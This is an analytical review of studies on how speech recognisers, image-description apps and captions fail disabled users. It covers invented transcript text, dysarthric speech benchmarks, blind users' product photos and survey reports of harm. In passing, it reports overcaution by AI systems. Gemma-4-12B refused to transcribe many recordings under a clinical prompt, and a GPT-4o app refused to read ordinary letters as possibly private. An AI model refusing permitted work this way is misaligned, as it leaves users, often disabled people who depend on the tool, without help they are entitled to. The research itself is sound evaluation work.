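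Whisper invented text in 1.7% of segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from controls. The difference was statistically significant, and it grew slightly (1.8% against 1.1%) when Koenecke and colleagues matched the groups on age, gender and other characteristics. They attribute the difference largely to pauses, which took up 41% of the audio from speakers with aphasia and 15% from controls. This explanation is plausible, but within the aphasia group, segments with invented text had only slightly more silence than the others (42.4% against 40.6%), so pauses raise the risk but don't predict very well which segments will contain invented text.

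By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 of the 187 segments were still transcribed with invented text. Nine of those came from speakers with aphasia.

The gap is much larger for stuttering. *J-j-j-just Stutter* (Sridhar and Wu, Interspeech 2025) used three-second clips from podcasts featuring people who stutter. Both researchers stutter. Sridhar transcribed 2,621 clips by hand and corrected the stutter labels on more than a quarter of them, often because earlier annotators had confused stuttering with ordinary hesitation. To find invented text, the researchers compared two runs of Whisper and checked the suspicious transcripts by hand.

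| Type of clip | Whisper large-v2, clips with invented text | Whisper large-v3, clips with invented text |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent speech | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| All stuttered speech | 14% | 2.9% |
| Stretched sounds | 15.4% | 1.5% |
| Repeated sounds | 22.6% | 6.9% |

These rates would probably be lower in ordinary dictation, because a three-second clip gives the model little context. Even on fluent clips, the word error rate was 23%. But clips were the same length in all groups, and the newer version still invented text about three times as often for stuttered speech as for fluent speech. Both versions did worst on repeated sounds, which the synthetic test set left out.

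Between the two versions, invented text in stuttered clips fell by about four-fifths, while the word error rate fell by a seventh, from 49% to 42%. Someone tracking only the word error rate would have missed most of the improvement, and would also miss a deterioration. The remaining inventions were often only a word or two long, but some were insulting. For example, Large-v3 transcribed one speaker's stuttered "earth" as "oink oink oink oink oink oink".

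### Newer transcription models

Koenecke and colleagues ran the same 187 segments through five competing companies' services, found no comparable inventions, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. They had chosen those segments because Whisper failed on them, so the test could not show how often other systems fail on different audio. *HALAS* has since found invented text from all seven models it examined, including three from Nvidia, at rates of 21% to 44% of clips. These rates do not represent everyday use, because the researchers picked difficult business calls on which the models disagreed and counted even a single unspoken "you" as invented text.

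Recognisers built on large language models also invent text. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech, three recent systems produced text for 25% to 29% of files that contained only noise. A model trained to recognise when the signal was uncertain produced text for 4.5%. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) found that two other models invented text at low rates on clear recordings, but at rates of up to 20% on noisy phone calls.

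These percentages can't be ranked against one another because their definitions of invented text differ too much. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) counts any transcript with a word error rate above 100% as invented. By that rule, one model had a rate of 27.9%, mostly because it put an introductory phrase before its transcripts, and a different prompt cut the rate to 2.9%. The rule would also miss a short false clause in a long, otherwise accurate transcript.

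OpenAI said that a model it released in December 2025 produced 89% fewer hallucinations than its original Whisper service (The Decoder, *OpenAI releases new models for its Realtime API*). That is a large improvement overall, but the figure doesn't show whether transcripts improved for people who stutter. OpenAI now recommends a newer model, GPT-Transcribe, and will shut down the Whisper service in February 2027. Whisper will remain in other companies' products after that date because anyone can download the model. Fortune (2024) reported 4.2 million downloads of one version in a month.

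OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) tells developers who supply a list of expected terms to check that the new model doesn't insert words from it. It also recommends testing on accents, background noise and short utterances. The checklist doesn't mention stuttering or other disfluent speech, so a developer could complete every item and release a product without ever testing it on someone who stutters.

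### Errors the reader cannot see

Word error rate doesn't measure how easily a reader can spot an error. Suppose a person dictates 100 sentences of ten words each. One speech recogniser gets one word wrong in every sentence, for a word error rate of 10%. Another gets every word right but adds an invented ten-word sentence, for a rate of 1%. A reader who sees "orchestra violence" in the first transcript will probably work out that the speaker said "violins", and will read the rest with more care. The invented sentence in the second transcript is grammatical and surrounded by accurate text, so nothing prompts the reader to doubt it.

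Invented text can matter even when it is rare. At the 1.7% rate that Koenecke and colleagues measured in 2023 for speakers with aphasia, someone who dictated 30 sentences a day would get an invented passage about every other day.

*Calm-Whisper* (2025) presents a fix that cuts Whisper's inventions on non-speech audio by over 80%. It treats inventions during speech as less of a concern because reviewers can usually recognise them and filter them out. That is fair for "Thanks for watching" at the end of a retelling of Cinderella, and ten stock phrases per model, such as "thank you" and "okay", made up 55% of the inventions in *HALAS* on average. But an AI judge rated more than a quarter of every model's inventions as severe, meaning that they contradicted or changed what the speaker had said.

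The argument also depends on the reviewer knowing what the speaker said. An employer who reads a transcribed job interview may never hear the recording, and the applicant may never see the transcript. Ordinary mishearings can be just as hard to spot when the transcript reads fluently. In *What Counts as an Error?*, the recogniser that best captured intended speech turned "you're a bully" into "you're bullied", which makes the bully the victim.

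Garbled words still matter, because a person with a severe stutter may not be able to use dictation at all if the system gets every second word wrong. Evaluators should report invented text separately from word error rate, and break it down by group of speakers. Somebody still has to listen to the recordings to count invented text, because the best detector tested on *HALAS* caught 58.5% of the transcripts that contained it, and nearly half of the transcripts it flagged contained none.

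## Dysarthric speech before and after systems were trained on it

Dysarthria is a motor speech disorder that makes articulation weak, slow or imprecise. People with dysarthria can still find their words and put them in order, unless they also have aphasia. Common causes include Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy, stroke and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which progressively destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. Many people with motor impairments depend on voice control, as Alsayegh and Masood (2025) point out in *Zero-Shot Recognition of Dysarthric Speech Using Commercial Automatic Speech Recognition*.

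Developers long had very little dysarthric speech to work with. From 2008 to 2023, the largest English collection suitable for standard, repeatable tests held 22 hours of speech from 16 speakers, according to *Community-Supported Shared Infrastructure in Support of Speech Accessibility* (Hasegawa-Johnson, Zheng and colleagues, 2024). Over those years, the best published error rates fell by a factor of three for dysarthric speech and five for typical speech.

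### The Speech Accessibility Project

The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign runs the Speech Accessibility Project to fill this gap, with support from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. It has recorded adults who have Parkinson's disease, ALS, cerebral palsy or Down syndrome, or who have had a stroke. Participants receive $180 in gift codes, and a caregiver who helps them can receive up to $90, according to the project's *Frequently asked questions*. Many potential participants had never heard of the project or distrusted research, so the team recruited through nearly 15 organisations that already served them. The Speech Accessibility Project (2025) reported that these partners had enrolled nearly 2,000 people. The current release, described on the project's *Conduct research through the project* page, contains 1,090 hours of recordings from about 1,130 of them.

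A speech-language pathologist listens to each volunteer and accepts only those with some audible impairment. By October 2023, 746 people with Parkinson's disease had registered and the project had turned away 463 because their speech was within normal limits. Accepted volunteers record about 400 prompts at home on their own devices, including commands for a digital assistant, sentences from novels and open questions. Mentors ask them to speak as they would on the couch with their family, because people tend to speak more clearly when they address a computer.

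Clinicians then rate 30 of each person's read sentences on features such as imprecise consonants, harsh voice and overall intelligibility. On each scale, 1 is within normal limits, 2 is mild, 3 and 4 are moderate, and 5 to 7 are severe. In the first release, which covered only Parkinson's disease, 76% of the rated recordings scored 1 for intelligibility and about 1.5% scored 5 or more. Most of these speakers sounded unusual but were easy to understand.

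### The 2025 challenge

*The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on 415 hours of this speech from 524 people. Teams trained their systems on recordings from 369 of the speakers. The organisers based the final ranking on 50 others, excluding any recording whose text also appeared in the training data.

Of the 22 teams that submitted valid results, 12 beat the baseline, OpenAI's Whisper large-v2 without extra training, which had a word error rate of 17.8%. The winning team, from Toyohashi University of Technology in Japan, reached 8.11% by further training Parakeet, a public speech recogniser from Nvidia. The other ten teams did not beat the baseline, even though they had 290 hours of relevant speech.

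The challenge also scored how much of the speaker's meaning survived. Phukon, Zheng and Hasegawa-Johnson (2025) had proposed this kind of metric in *Aligning ASR Evaluation with Human and LLM Judgments*. Six people compared transcripts with the correct text and rated how well they could understand the speaker's meaning. A regression on those ratings set the weights of three automatic scores:

SemScore = 0.40 × entailment + 0.28 × semantic similarity + 0.32 × phonetic similarity

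Entailment is a language model's estimate of whether the transcript and the reference imply each other. Semantic similarity compares the two texts' representations inside a language model, and phonetic similarity compares how they would sound. The metric correlated with human judgments at 0.89.

Zheng and colleagues give the example of a speaker who asks "how do you spell exercise". One system transcribed this as "how do you feel exercise", which has a word error rate of 20% and a SemScore of 42%. Another transcribed it as "how to spell exercise", which a voice assistant could answer. That transcript has a word error rate of 40% and a SemScore of 90%.

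Across the teams' 29 best systems, SemScore and word error rate had a correlation of −0.96, and the same team won on both. SemScore is therefore more useful for judging individual sentences than for ranking systems. Even there, its phonetic component is somewhat suspect, because "fifty" and "fifteen" sound similar but mean different things.

### Twenty-five systems without extra training

The May 2026 study by Moure, Pokel and colleagues, *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, ranked 25 downloadable systems before adapting any of them, using 11,218 clinician-rated recordings from 437 of the project's speakers. Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR had the lowest word error rate, 13.4%, and Whisper large-v3 had 14.4%. Larger models were not reliably better. Google's Gemma-4-12B, seven times the size of Qwen3-ASR, had an error rate of 41%, about three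 times as high.

The table gives the results by severity, which here means the average of all the clinicians' ratings for a recording, rounded to a whole number.

| Severity | Recordings | Qwen3-ASR | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,519 | 4.4% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 7,111 | 11.3% | 12.6% |
| 3 | 1,436 | 35.7% | 36.2% |
| 4 | 142 | 47.7% | 48.3% |
| 5 | 10 | 73.6% | 80.5% |

Error rates roughly triple between levels 2 and 3. At level 3, a five-word command would contain nearly two wrong words on average. Moure and colleagues call this the steepest step, although the rise from level 4 to level 5 is larger in percentage points. That larger rise depends on ten recordings. Since 86% of the recordings are at level 1 or 2, the 13.4% average mainly describes people with mild impairments.

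### Telling the model the diagnosis

Some of these systems accept written instructions along with the audio, so a clinic could tell the model that the speaker has cerebral palsy and how it usually affects speech. Moure and colleagues tried this on ten models, first with the diagnosis alone and then with the clinicians' ratings added. The extra information made almost no difference to some models and made others less accurate. The error rate of Voxtral Small, from the French company Mistral, rose from 13.9% to 14.9% with the diagnosis and to 18.9% with the full profile. The error rate of a reasoning version of Gemma-4-4B rose from 30% to 51%. The one clear improvement in the wider results came from IBM's Granite-Speech 3.3, whose error rate fell from 23.7% to 21.3%.

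The profile's content seems to have mattered very little. Given the profile of a speaker with a different condition, Voxtral had an error rate of 19.0%, almost the same as with the correct profile. Unrelated text of the same length gave 17.0%, and extra transcription instructions gave 15.3%.

With a clinical prompt, Gemma-4-12B refused to transcribe about 24% of recordings, up from 2.4%, and 52% of the short assistant commands. It responded to the recorded commands as if they were requests to it, and declined to carry them out. This failure would be especially frustrating for someone who relies on a voice assistant.

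### Light fine-tuning

Training worked much better than prompting. Moure and colleagues trained Voxtral with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. They trained it on about four-fifths of the speakers, tested it on the rest, and rotated the groups until they had tested it on every speaker. The overall error rate fell from 13.9% to 6.7%.

| Condition | Speakers | Before training | After training |
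|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson's disease | 249 | 7.5% | 3.7% |
| ALS | 70 | 18.3% | 5.9% |
| Down syndrome | 21 | 25.7% | 15.2% |
| Cerebral palsy | 97 | 34.7% | 18.0% |

Every group benefited from training, and speakers with ALS benefited most. But the error rate for speakers with cerebral palsy was 4.6 times that for speakers with Parkinson's disease before training and 4.9 times after. Speakers with Parkinson's disease made 67% of the test recordings. If each of the four conditions counted equally, the average error rate after training would be 10.7% instead of 6.7%.

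The researchers also trained a version that received clinical profiles. On average it was no better than the audio-only version, but it lowered the error rate by 11.7 points on recordings where the audio-only version's rate was above 40%. They conclude that context is most valuable on the hardest speech. Part of this gain is probably an artefact of how they chose the recordings. If an evaluator selects cases where one system did badly, a second system of equal quality will usually do better on them, because some of the first system's failures were due to chance. It is also hard to attribute the gain to the clinical information itself, because another speaker's profile worked just as well overall.

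### Commercial services on TORGO

Moure and colleagues tested only models that anyone can download. In September 2025, Alsayegh and Masood tested eight commercial services on TORGO, an older collection with eight dysarthric speakers, five with cerebral palsy and three with ALS. They used 736 recordings of at least three words each.

| Severity label in TORGO | Speakers | Lowest word error rate | Highest word error rate |
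|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 3.9% (GPT-4o) | 8.7% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Moderate | 2 | 18.4% (Whisper) | 30.4% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Severe | 4 | 49.4% (Whisper) | 65.3% (GPT-4o Mini) |

GPT-4o had the lowest error rate of any service on speakers with mild dysarthria, at 3.9%, but one of the highest on speakers with severe dysarthria, at 60.1%. A prompt that described the speech as dysarthric and asked for a verbatim transcript without guessing cut the error rate on severe speakers to 52.8%, and all four of them benefited. The prompt may have worked by stopping GPT-4o from "correcting" unclear speech into something more fluent. Even with the prompt, GPT-4o did slightly worse on severe speakers than Whisper did without one. The prompt also raised GPT-4o's error rate on mild speakers to 5.8%, and it did not help Google's Gemini models.

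Eight speakers are far too few for firm conclusions, and the companies have since released newer models. But the TORGO results show how much an average depends on which speakers are included. Whisper's error rate over all 736 TORGO recordings works out to about 27%, nearly twice its 14.4% on the Speech Accessibility Project's rated recordings. Speakers with severe dysarthria supplied 38% of the TORGO recordings, while only 21 of the 11,218 recordings in the Speech Accessibility Project test (0.2%) counted as severe. The two collections define severity differently, but no plausible difference in definition would explain a gap that large.

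### What the specialised averages leave out

Both the 2025 challenge and the 2026 study cap the error rate of each recording at 100%:

capped error = min(1, WER)

If someone says "lights off" and the recogniser outputs twenty unrelated words, the uncapped error rate is 1,000%. The capped rate is 100%, the same as for a blank transcript. The user would probably notice a blank transcript and repeat the command, but twenty unrelated words might trigger an unintended action, such as sending a message.

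The cap is useful because some models get stuck and write "no no no" hundreds of times, and the length of the loop depends mostly on the software's output limit. Without a cap, a few such transcripts could outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. But the cap can also hide a real decline in accuracy. When Moure and colleagues gave the clinical profile to the reasoning version of MiniCPM-o, it inserted about 27 more wrong words for every 100 words spoken, yet its capped error rate fell by 0.6 points. A sensible compromise is to publish both the capped average and the share of recordings above 100%, as Moure and colleagues do.

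The cap also affects people with severe dysarthria more than others. Many of their recordings already have error rates close to 100%, so a system can get worse for them with little effect on the score.

Stroke speakers are almost absent from these results. The rated recordings in the 2026 study include none, because no stroke speaker had complete ratings, and the final test set of the 2025 challenge had too few for a separate result. The Speech Accessibility Project is running a second challenge in 2026, with a larger collection and a better balance of conditions. This challenge keeps the cap but ranks systems mainly by character error rate. For one entry, *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech* (Nguyen, Dinh and Phan, 2026) reports a character error rate of 8.6% on stroke speakers, down from 20.6% before training. That result is based on only four speakers, and its 95% interval runs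 from 3% to 17%.

Few recordings come from speakers with severe dysarthria. After fine-tuning, Voxtral still had an error rate of 61.6% on the 21 severe recordings, compared with 3.1% on the mild ones. Nguyen and colleagues found that several changes to their system made no difference overall but worsened results for slow or severely affected speakers.

Repeated sentences can also make a system seem more accurate than it is. Participants in the project read many of the same prompts, so a test speaker's sentence may already be in the training data. Hasegawa-Johnson and colleagues trained a recogniser on the first release and tested it on new speakers. Its word error rate was 5.2% on sentences from the training set and 23.7% on new ones. The 2025 challenge avoided this problem by excluding repeated text. The 5.2% figure is still somewhat relevant to a person who mostly wants to set alarms and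 add things to a shopping list, because a system can learn common commands in advance, but it is little help in predicting how well that person could dictate a letter.

### Is the gap a matter of missing data?

Zheng and colleagues say speech recognition performs poorly for people with speech disabilities partly because public training data is limited. Moure and colleagues attribute the weakness of multimodal models to a lack of similar speech in their training rather than to any fundamental limitation.

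The average results support them. Training a small set of added weights on some people's dysarthric speech was enough to halve the error rate for people new to the system. Nguyen and colleagues trained on about 950 hours of speech from more than 1,100 speakers and found that the speakers who were hardest to recognize improved most. They grouped 124 new speakers by Whisper's character error rate and compared Parakeet's results before and after training, which avoids most of the selection problem described above. The table covers only sentences that were not in the training data.

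| Whisper's character error rate | Speakers | Parakeet before training | Parakeet after training | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 37 | 2.4% | 1.9% | 20% |
| 5% to 15% | 38 | 5.6% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 15% to 30% | 23 | 17.0% | 10.9% | 36% |
| 30% or more | 26 | 51.9% | 30.6% | 41% |

This is what one would expect if recognisers had simply lacked examples of such speech. But recognisers still do poorly on the last group. On TORGO, Whisper's transcripts of severe speakers had a similar character error rate, 29.4%, and about half of the words in them were wrong. After training, the error rate for the hardest speakers was only 16.4% over all recordings, but most of those recordings were of sentences from the training data. Including those sentences in the test would have made the problem look half as bad.

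More hours of speech from people with the same diagnosis may not be enough either. Speakers with Parkinson's disease supplied 73% of the training speech in the 2025 challenge, but the winning system's average error rate per speaker was 9.6% for Parkinson's disease and 5.1% for ALS. The standard deviations were 14.0 points for Parkinson's disease and 3.3 for ALS. The Parkinson's figure is larger than the average itself, which means that a few speakers had far higher error rates than the rest. Those speakers may have sounded unlike most others with the disease, since the collection includes people who speak extremely fast, extremely slowly or with very long runs of stuttering.

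None of this refutes the missing-data explanation, because the training sets lack speech like theirs. The explanation seems right for mild and moderate dysarthria and unproven for severe dysarthria. To test it, researchers could hold the total hours of training speech constant and raise the share from speakers with severe dysarthria. They would also need to know how much a human listener unfamiliar with the speaker could understand, since some recordings may not contain enough information to identify the words. The project's transcripts don't show this, because the transcribers of read sentences started from the text the speaker had been asked to read.

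Training on a user's own recordings may help where training on other people's speech does not. For the 30 speakers with the highest error rates among those Nguyen and colleagues had included in training, the system's character error rate was 5.8% on new recordings of sentences the speakers had already contributed and 29.0% on new sentences. This gap is somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers picked the speakers by the same system's errors and the recordings came from the same sessions. It still suggests that a person with severe dysarthria could train a device to recognize a fixed set of commands well before free dictation becomes usable.

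## AI descriptions for blind people and captions for deaf people

A blind person who asks an app to read a label, or a deaf person who follows a meeting through captions, often can't check the output against the original, because they are using the software in place of sight or hearing. Someone who dictates a message knows what they said, so they can usually check the transcript.

Many apps that describe pictures for blind people now run on a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States who regularly use such apps. Three-quarters used AI at least once a week to identify packaged products such as food and toiletries. Two-thirds said taking a good photograph was the hardest part, and most needed two or three attempts. The error they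 met most often was an accurate caption that lacked the detail they wanted, such as "beans" with no mention of the kind. Wrong details were less frequent but could be more dangerous. One respondent, whose husband is very allergic to peaches, had an app identify tinned pears as peaches.

### Product photographs taken by blind people

Garg and colleagues then tested four models on 1,859 photos from VizWiz, a service through which blind people sent photos to sighted helpers. Five crowd workers had already reviewed each photo, describing it if they could and flagging flaws such as blur. The team started with 23,431 photos and kept those that contained text and that at least three of the five workers could describe. They counted a photo as clean if at least four workers saw no flaws, and as flawed if at least four flagged one.

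The researchers searched both sets by hand for pictures of a single packaged product. They labelled each picture with its product type, brand and variety (soup, Campbell's, tomato), and a second researcher checked every label. Four researchers then read all 7,436 captions without knowing which model had written them. A caption had to get all three parts right, so "grilled chicken" for fried chicken counted as an error.

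| Photographs | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| All flawed | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| Only rotated | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Only badly framed | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Only blurred | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Several flaws | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

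GPT-4.1 made about 17 times as many errors per flawed photograph as per clean one. The models also differ much more on flawed photographs, where the best and worst are 39 points apart, compared with 12 points on clean ones.

In a regression covering all four models, blur cut the odds of a correct caption (right captions divided by wrong ones) the most, by 88.3%, compared with 84.5% for bad framing and 79.5% for rotation. But bad framing hurt Gemini most, and rotation hurt Molmo most. Flaws also tended to occur together, and GPT-4.1 correctly captioned only 57% of the pictures that were both blurred and rotated.

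The type of package mattered less. Survey respondents complained about round bottles and tins, but curved labels made no significant difference in the test. Large panels of text, such as nutrition tables, lowered Molmo's accuracy on clean photographs from 87% to 73% but had almost no effect on GPT-4.1. The respondents' complaint may still be justified, because they were often trying to read all the instructions on a bottle, while the test measured only whether the models could identify the product.

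Some of the wrong captions were confident guesses. In a badly framed photograph of a 12-pack of Sprite Zero, the word "zero" is legible but the brand is not. GPT-4.1 captioned it as Dr Pepper and the other three models as Pepsi. Molmo described the lid of a lemon tea pod as a box of butter and added a company address. The prompt may have encouraged such guesses, since it asked for brand and variety and told the models to avoid vague language. The scoring treated a missing detail and a false one as the same error, although a user who hears only "a soft drink" at least knows to try again.

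### Why earlier tests left these pictures out

Blind people take many flawed photographs, such as blurred ones, but Garg and colleagues found that earlier researchers had labelled them "other", excluded them from analysis or left them for future work. Part of the reason is that a test needs a correct answer, and people may not agree on what a blurred picture shows. The team spent more than three months labelling the flawed photographs. The usual automatic scores don't help much, because they compare a caption's wording with a reference caption, so a caption that names the wrong flavour of soup can still score highly.

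Many developers also hold users responsible for the quality of their photographs and ask them to take better ones. Several survey respondents had other disabilities that made it hard to hold a phone steady, and some who had been blind since birth did not know how to fix a picture that an app rejected.

Even this test left out some of the hardest cases. The team found 1,696 flawed photographs of products but dropped 566 of them, a third, mostly because nobody could identify the product with certainty. The audit of transcription services for people with aphasia similarly excluded recordings with unintelligible words. The 75% therefore applies to flawed photographs in which a sighted person can identify the product. For the others, the best answer would be that the picture doesn't show enough, but the test didn't measure how often the models gave that answer.

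GPT-4.1 was right on 84% of the 1,859 pictures in the two sets combined. This is not an average for everyday use, because the researchers chose the mix and excluded pictures with only mild flaws.

The newest models in the published results, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, date from the first half of 2025. OpenAI and Google have released much stronger models since, so the 75% may well be too low for current apps. Any improvement would have to be on the flawed pictures, because GPT-4.1 was already nearly perfect on the clean ones. Garg and colleagues have released their labelled photographs, so a developer can run the same test on a current model. The captions would probably need to be scored by hand again, because AI judges can be too lenient about slightly wrong product names. *VIABLE* (2026), a benchmark for AI judges of assistance to visually impaired people, may help show when an automatic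 judge is good enough. Newer models might also have seen the VizWiz pictures in training, which would inflate their scores.

### Asking follow-up questions

Many tasks require more than the name of a product. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for two weeks in late 2024. The app described each photograph in one sentence, and the user could then ask questions about the photograph.

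The picture fully supported 92% of the 551 opening descriptions. The follow-up answers were much worse. Participants asked 549 questions that the photograph contained enough information to answer, and 22% of the answers were wholly or partly wrong. The app declined to answer another 11%. An evaluator who scored only the opening descriptions would have missed most of these failures.

Users most often asked the app to read text, and its answers to these requests were among the least reliable, with 35% containing false information. Many of these errors were small, such as 200 mg for 100 mg or the wrong cooking time. The app often refused to read letters and labels because they might be private, but it tended to answer when the text was illegible.

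Participants nevertheless rated their trust in the app at 3.76 out of 5 on average, and gave one of the two lowest ratings to only 26 of the 446 entries they rated. They typically gave low ratings when they had found out that the answer was wrong. One man asked whether his cheese had blue mould on it, and the app found none, but a friend nearby could see the mould. If he had been alone, he might have rated the same answer as trustworthy.

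### Who reports harm

Both studies counted errors but did not measure how many users were harmed. Between July and October 2025, the American Foundation for the Blind asked about harm in a survey of 1,735 U.S. adults, 1,070 of whom had a disability or health condition. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) reported the main results in March. *Innovation for Access* (Hanuschock and Silverman, 2026), published in August, analyzed image descriptions and captions more closely and excluded people whose later answers showed that they had not really used them.

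The survey asked whether each tool had ever made a mistake that hurt the user or made their life harder. The table gives the August counts and the 95% intervals calculated from them.

| Tool | Group | Users | Reported harm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image descriptions | Blind or low vision | 290 | 61 (21%) | 17–26% |
| Image descriptions | Sighted, with another disability | 168 | 14 (8%) | 5–14% |
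| Image descriptions | Nondisabled | 164 | 15 (9%) | 6–15% |
| Captions | Deaf or hard of hearing | 54 | 13 (24%) | 15–37% |
| Captions | Hearing, with another disability | 473 | 57 (12%) | 9–15% |
| Captions | Nondisabled | 315 | 14 (4%) | 3–7% |

Hanuschock and Silverman print 15% for hearing people with other disabilities, but 57 out of 473 is 12%. Either way, the pattern differs between the two tools. Disabled people who can see report no more harm from image descriptions than nondisabled people do, while disabled people who can hear report almost three times as much harm from captions as nondisabled people. Some of them may rely on captions because they find speech hard to process or follow, but the survey doesn't establish this.

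The harms varied widely in severity. An AI tool gave one participant wrong information about a tax form, and a sighted person caught the error before it led to a serious filing mistake. Another participant asked for the directions on a tube of ointment and was told to chew four tablets twice a day. Captions gave someone the wrong date for their citizenship ceremony. One caption user wrote: "One skipped word almost killed my dog. Literally." A skipped word is especially hard for a deaf reader to notice because the remaining sentence may still read well.

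### Heavier use, higher stakes or no way to check

Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that blind and deaf users suffer more harm because they can't check the output against the original and because they use these tools for more important tasks. Both explanations are plausible, but a simpler one is that these users use the tools far more often. In the same data, 51% of blind and low-vision users used image descriptions at least once a day, compared with 9% of sighted users. For captions, the figures were 54% of deaf and hard-of-hearing users and 20% of hearing users.

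By a rough calculation, heavier use alone could explain the whole gap in reported harm for image descriptions and most of the gap for captions. Suppose a daily user uses the tool 365 times a year, a weekly user 52 times and everyone else 12 times. Blind users would then use image descriptions about four times as much as sighted users, but they are only 2.4 times as likely to report harm. Deaf users would use captions about 2.2 times as much as hearing users, and they are 2.7 times as likely to report harm. These estimates are crude, partly because the published shares for sighted users add up to 110%.

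So the harm rates don't prove that a single error harms a blind person more. This hardly matters for deciding whom to test, since a system with the same error rate for everyone would still hurt more of the people who depend on it all day. It matters more for turning harm rates into weights for a final score, because multiplying by both use and harm could count use twice.

The evidence on stakes comes mainly from individual stories, because the survey didn't measure how important each task was. Reading text was the most common use of descriptions in both groups, reported by 93% of blind and low-vision users and 60% of sighted users. Of the blind and low-vision users, 76% used the tools for details such as the contents of a can. GPT-4o made many mistakes reading text in the diary study. Blind users may therefore meet more errors per use, as well as more serious ones, even before accounting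 for the quality of their photographs.

There is better evidence that errors are hard to notice. Garg and colleagues cite an experiment in which blind participants noticed only about half the errors made by a food-recognition app. In their own survey, more than half of respondents said they rarely or never checked a product description with a sighted person. The same mistake is therefore more harmful to them than to someone who can look at the tin.

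In the survey, mistakes by voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa had harmed 121 disabled and 76 nondisabled users, about 13% of the users in each group. The two groups used assistants at similar rates. If disabled participants were simply readier to report harm, they should have reported more of it here too. There may be no gap here because people can often tell when an assistant has misheard them. But only 31 participants had a speech disability, too few to change the overall rate much, and the written comments suggest that being misunderstood was an especially acute problem for them.

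### Why disabled users rated descriptions as more accurate

Disabled users reported more harm from image descriptions than nondisabled users did, but also rated them slightly more accurate. 68% of disabled users called the descriptions mostly or extremely accurate, compared with 59% of nondisabled users. A smaller share of disabled users than nondisabled users rated captions "mostly accurate" (50% compared with 59%). Silverman and colleagues conclude that disabled people find it easier to detect errors in captions than in image descriptions.

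This interpretation is reasonable for descriptions and fits the diary study, where trust fell when users could check. It is weaker for captions because about 90% of the disabled caption users could hear. The lower rating therefore mostly reflects people who could compare the captions with the sound, and it is weak evidence of how many errors deaf people notice.

Blind users may also be comparing the app with a poorer alternative, such as waiting for a sighted visitor or using an older app. Older apps were much worse. In an earlier study by some of the diary study's researchers, only 32% of descriptions matched how a person would describe the scene. The nine-point gap in ratings is also only slightly larger than chance would often produce with 164 nondisabled users. Whatever the reason for the gap, developers shouldn't treat high ratings from blind users as evidence that the descriptions are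 correct.

### What the survey can and cannot show

People can report only the harm they know about. If a blind person took the wrong dose and felt no effect, or never connected a rash with a misread label, the survey would record no harm. This probably makes the true gap between blind and sighted users larger than the reported one. The effects of other biases are harder to predict. The question covered everything from annoyance to danger, and it wasn't limited to a specific period, so people who had used the tools for years had more experiences that could lead them to answer yes.

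The survey also included only people who use AI, so it left out anyone who had stopped using it after a bad mistake. The participants were unusually well educated (40% held a master's or doctoral degree) and may be better than most at spotting errors or finding help.

The deaf and hard-of-hearing group is large enough to show that these users report more harm than nondisabled users, but too small to show how much more. If five of the 54 had answered differently, the rate could have been 15% or 33% instead of 24%. The group is also too small to compare people who hear nothing with those who hear fairly well, or daily users with occasional ones. Testing the explanations above would require comparing people who use captions equally often. The 95% intervals account only for chance, not for bias from who chose to take part.

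### How blind people check and contest the output

Blind people question what their apps tell them. In September and October 2023, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 frequent users of such apps, all but one of them totally blind, for *Misfitting With AI* (2024). Most advised new users to start by experimenting with things they already knew or that didn't matter much. One participant tried Be My AI in a familiar bar and found it listed brands of tequila the bar didn't sell.

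With experience, people learn to correct some errors without checking. When an app reads a web address as ending in "dot corn", they know the address ends in "dot com". They also use touch and sound. One participant rejected "ice pop" as a description of a package because it felt like corn on the cob, and another could tell tins of vegetables apart by shaking them. For important tasks they ask a sighted person they trust, and for minor ones they may ask whoever is around, such as the driver who picks them up.

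These methods work best on errors that clash with something the user knows, and are much less useful when the wrong answer is plausible. An app told one participant to complete some paperwork by October 1st, which would not have seemed odd, but the "10/01" on the page meant January 10th. Many participants avoided tasks where errors were likely and hard to check, such as looking for stains on clothes. That is sensible, but it means an app can have few reported failures on a task because people have stopped using it for that.

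Another common method is to try a second app. One participant got "clock" from one app and "hat" from another, and didn't know which to believe. Agreement between apps can also mislead. According to Garg and colleagues, Seeing AI, Be My AI and ChatGPT all used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, so they may well have made the same mistakes. Even models from different companies can give the same wrong answer, as when Gemini, Llama and Molmo misidentified the Sprite as Pepsi. A check that doesn't involve another AI is safer. One man asked Be My AI for the extension number of his office phone, then dialled it to see whether his phone would ring, and reached the school counsellor instead.

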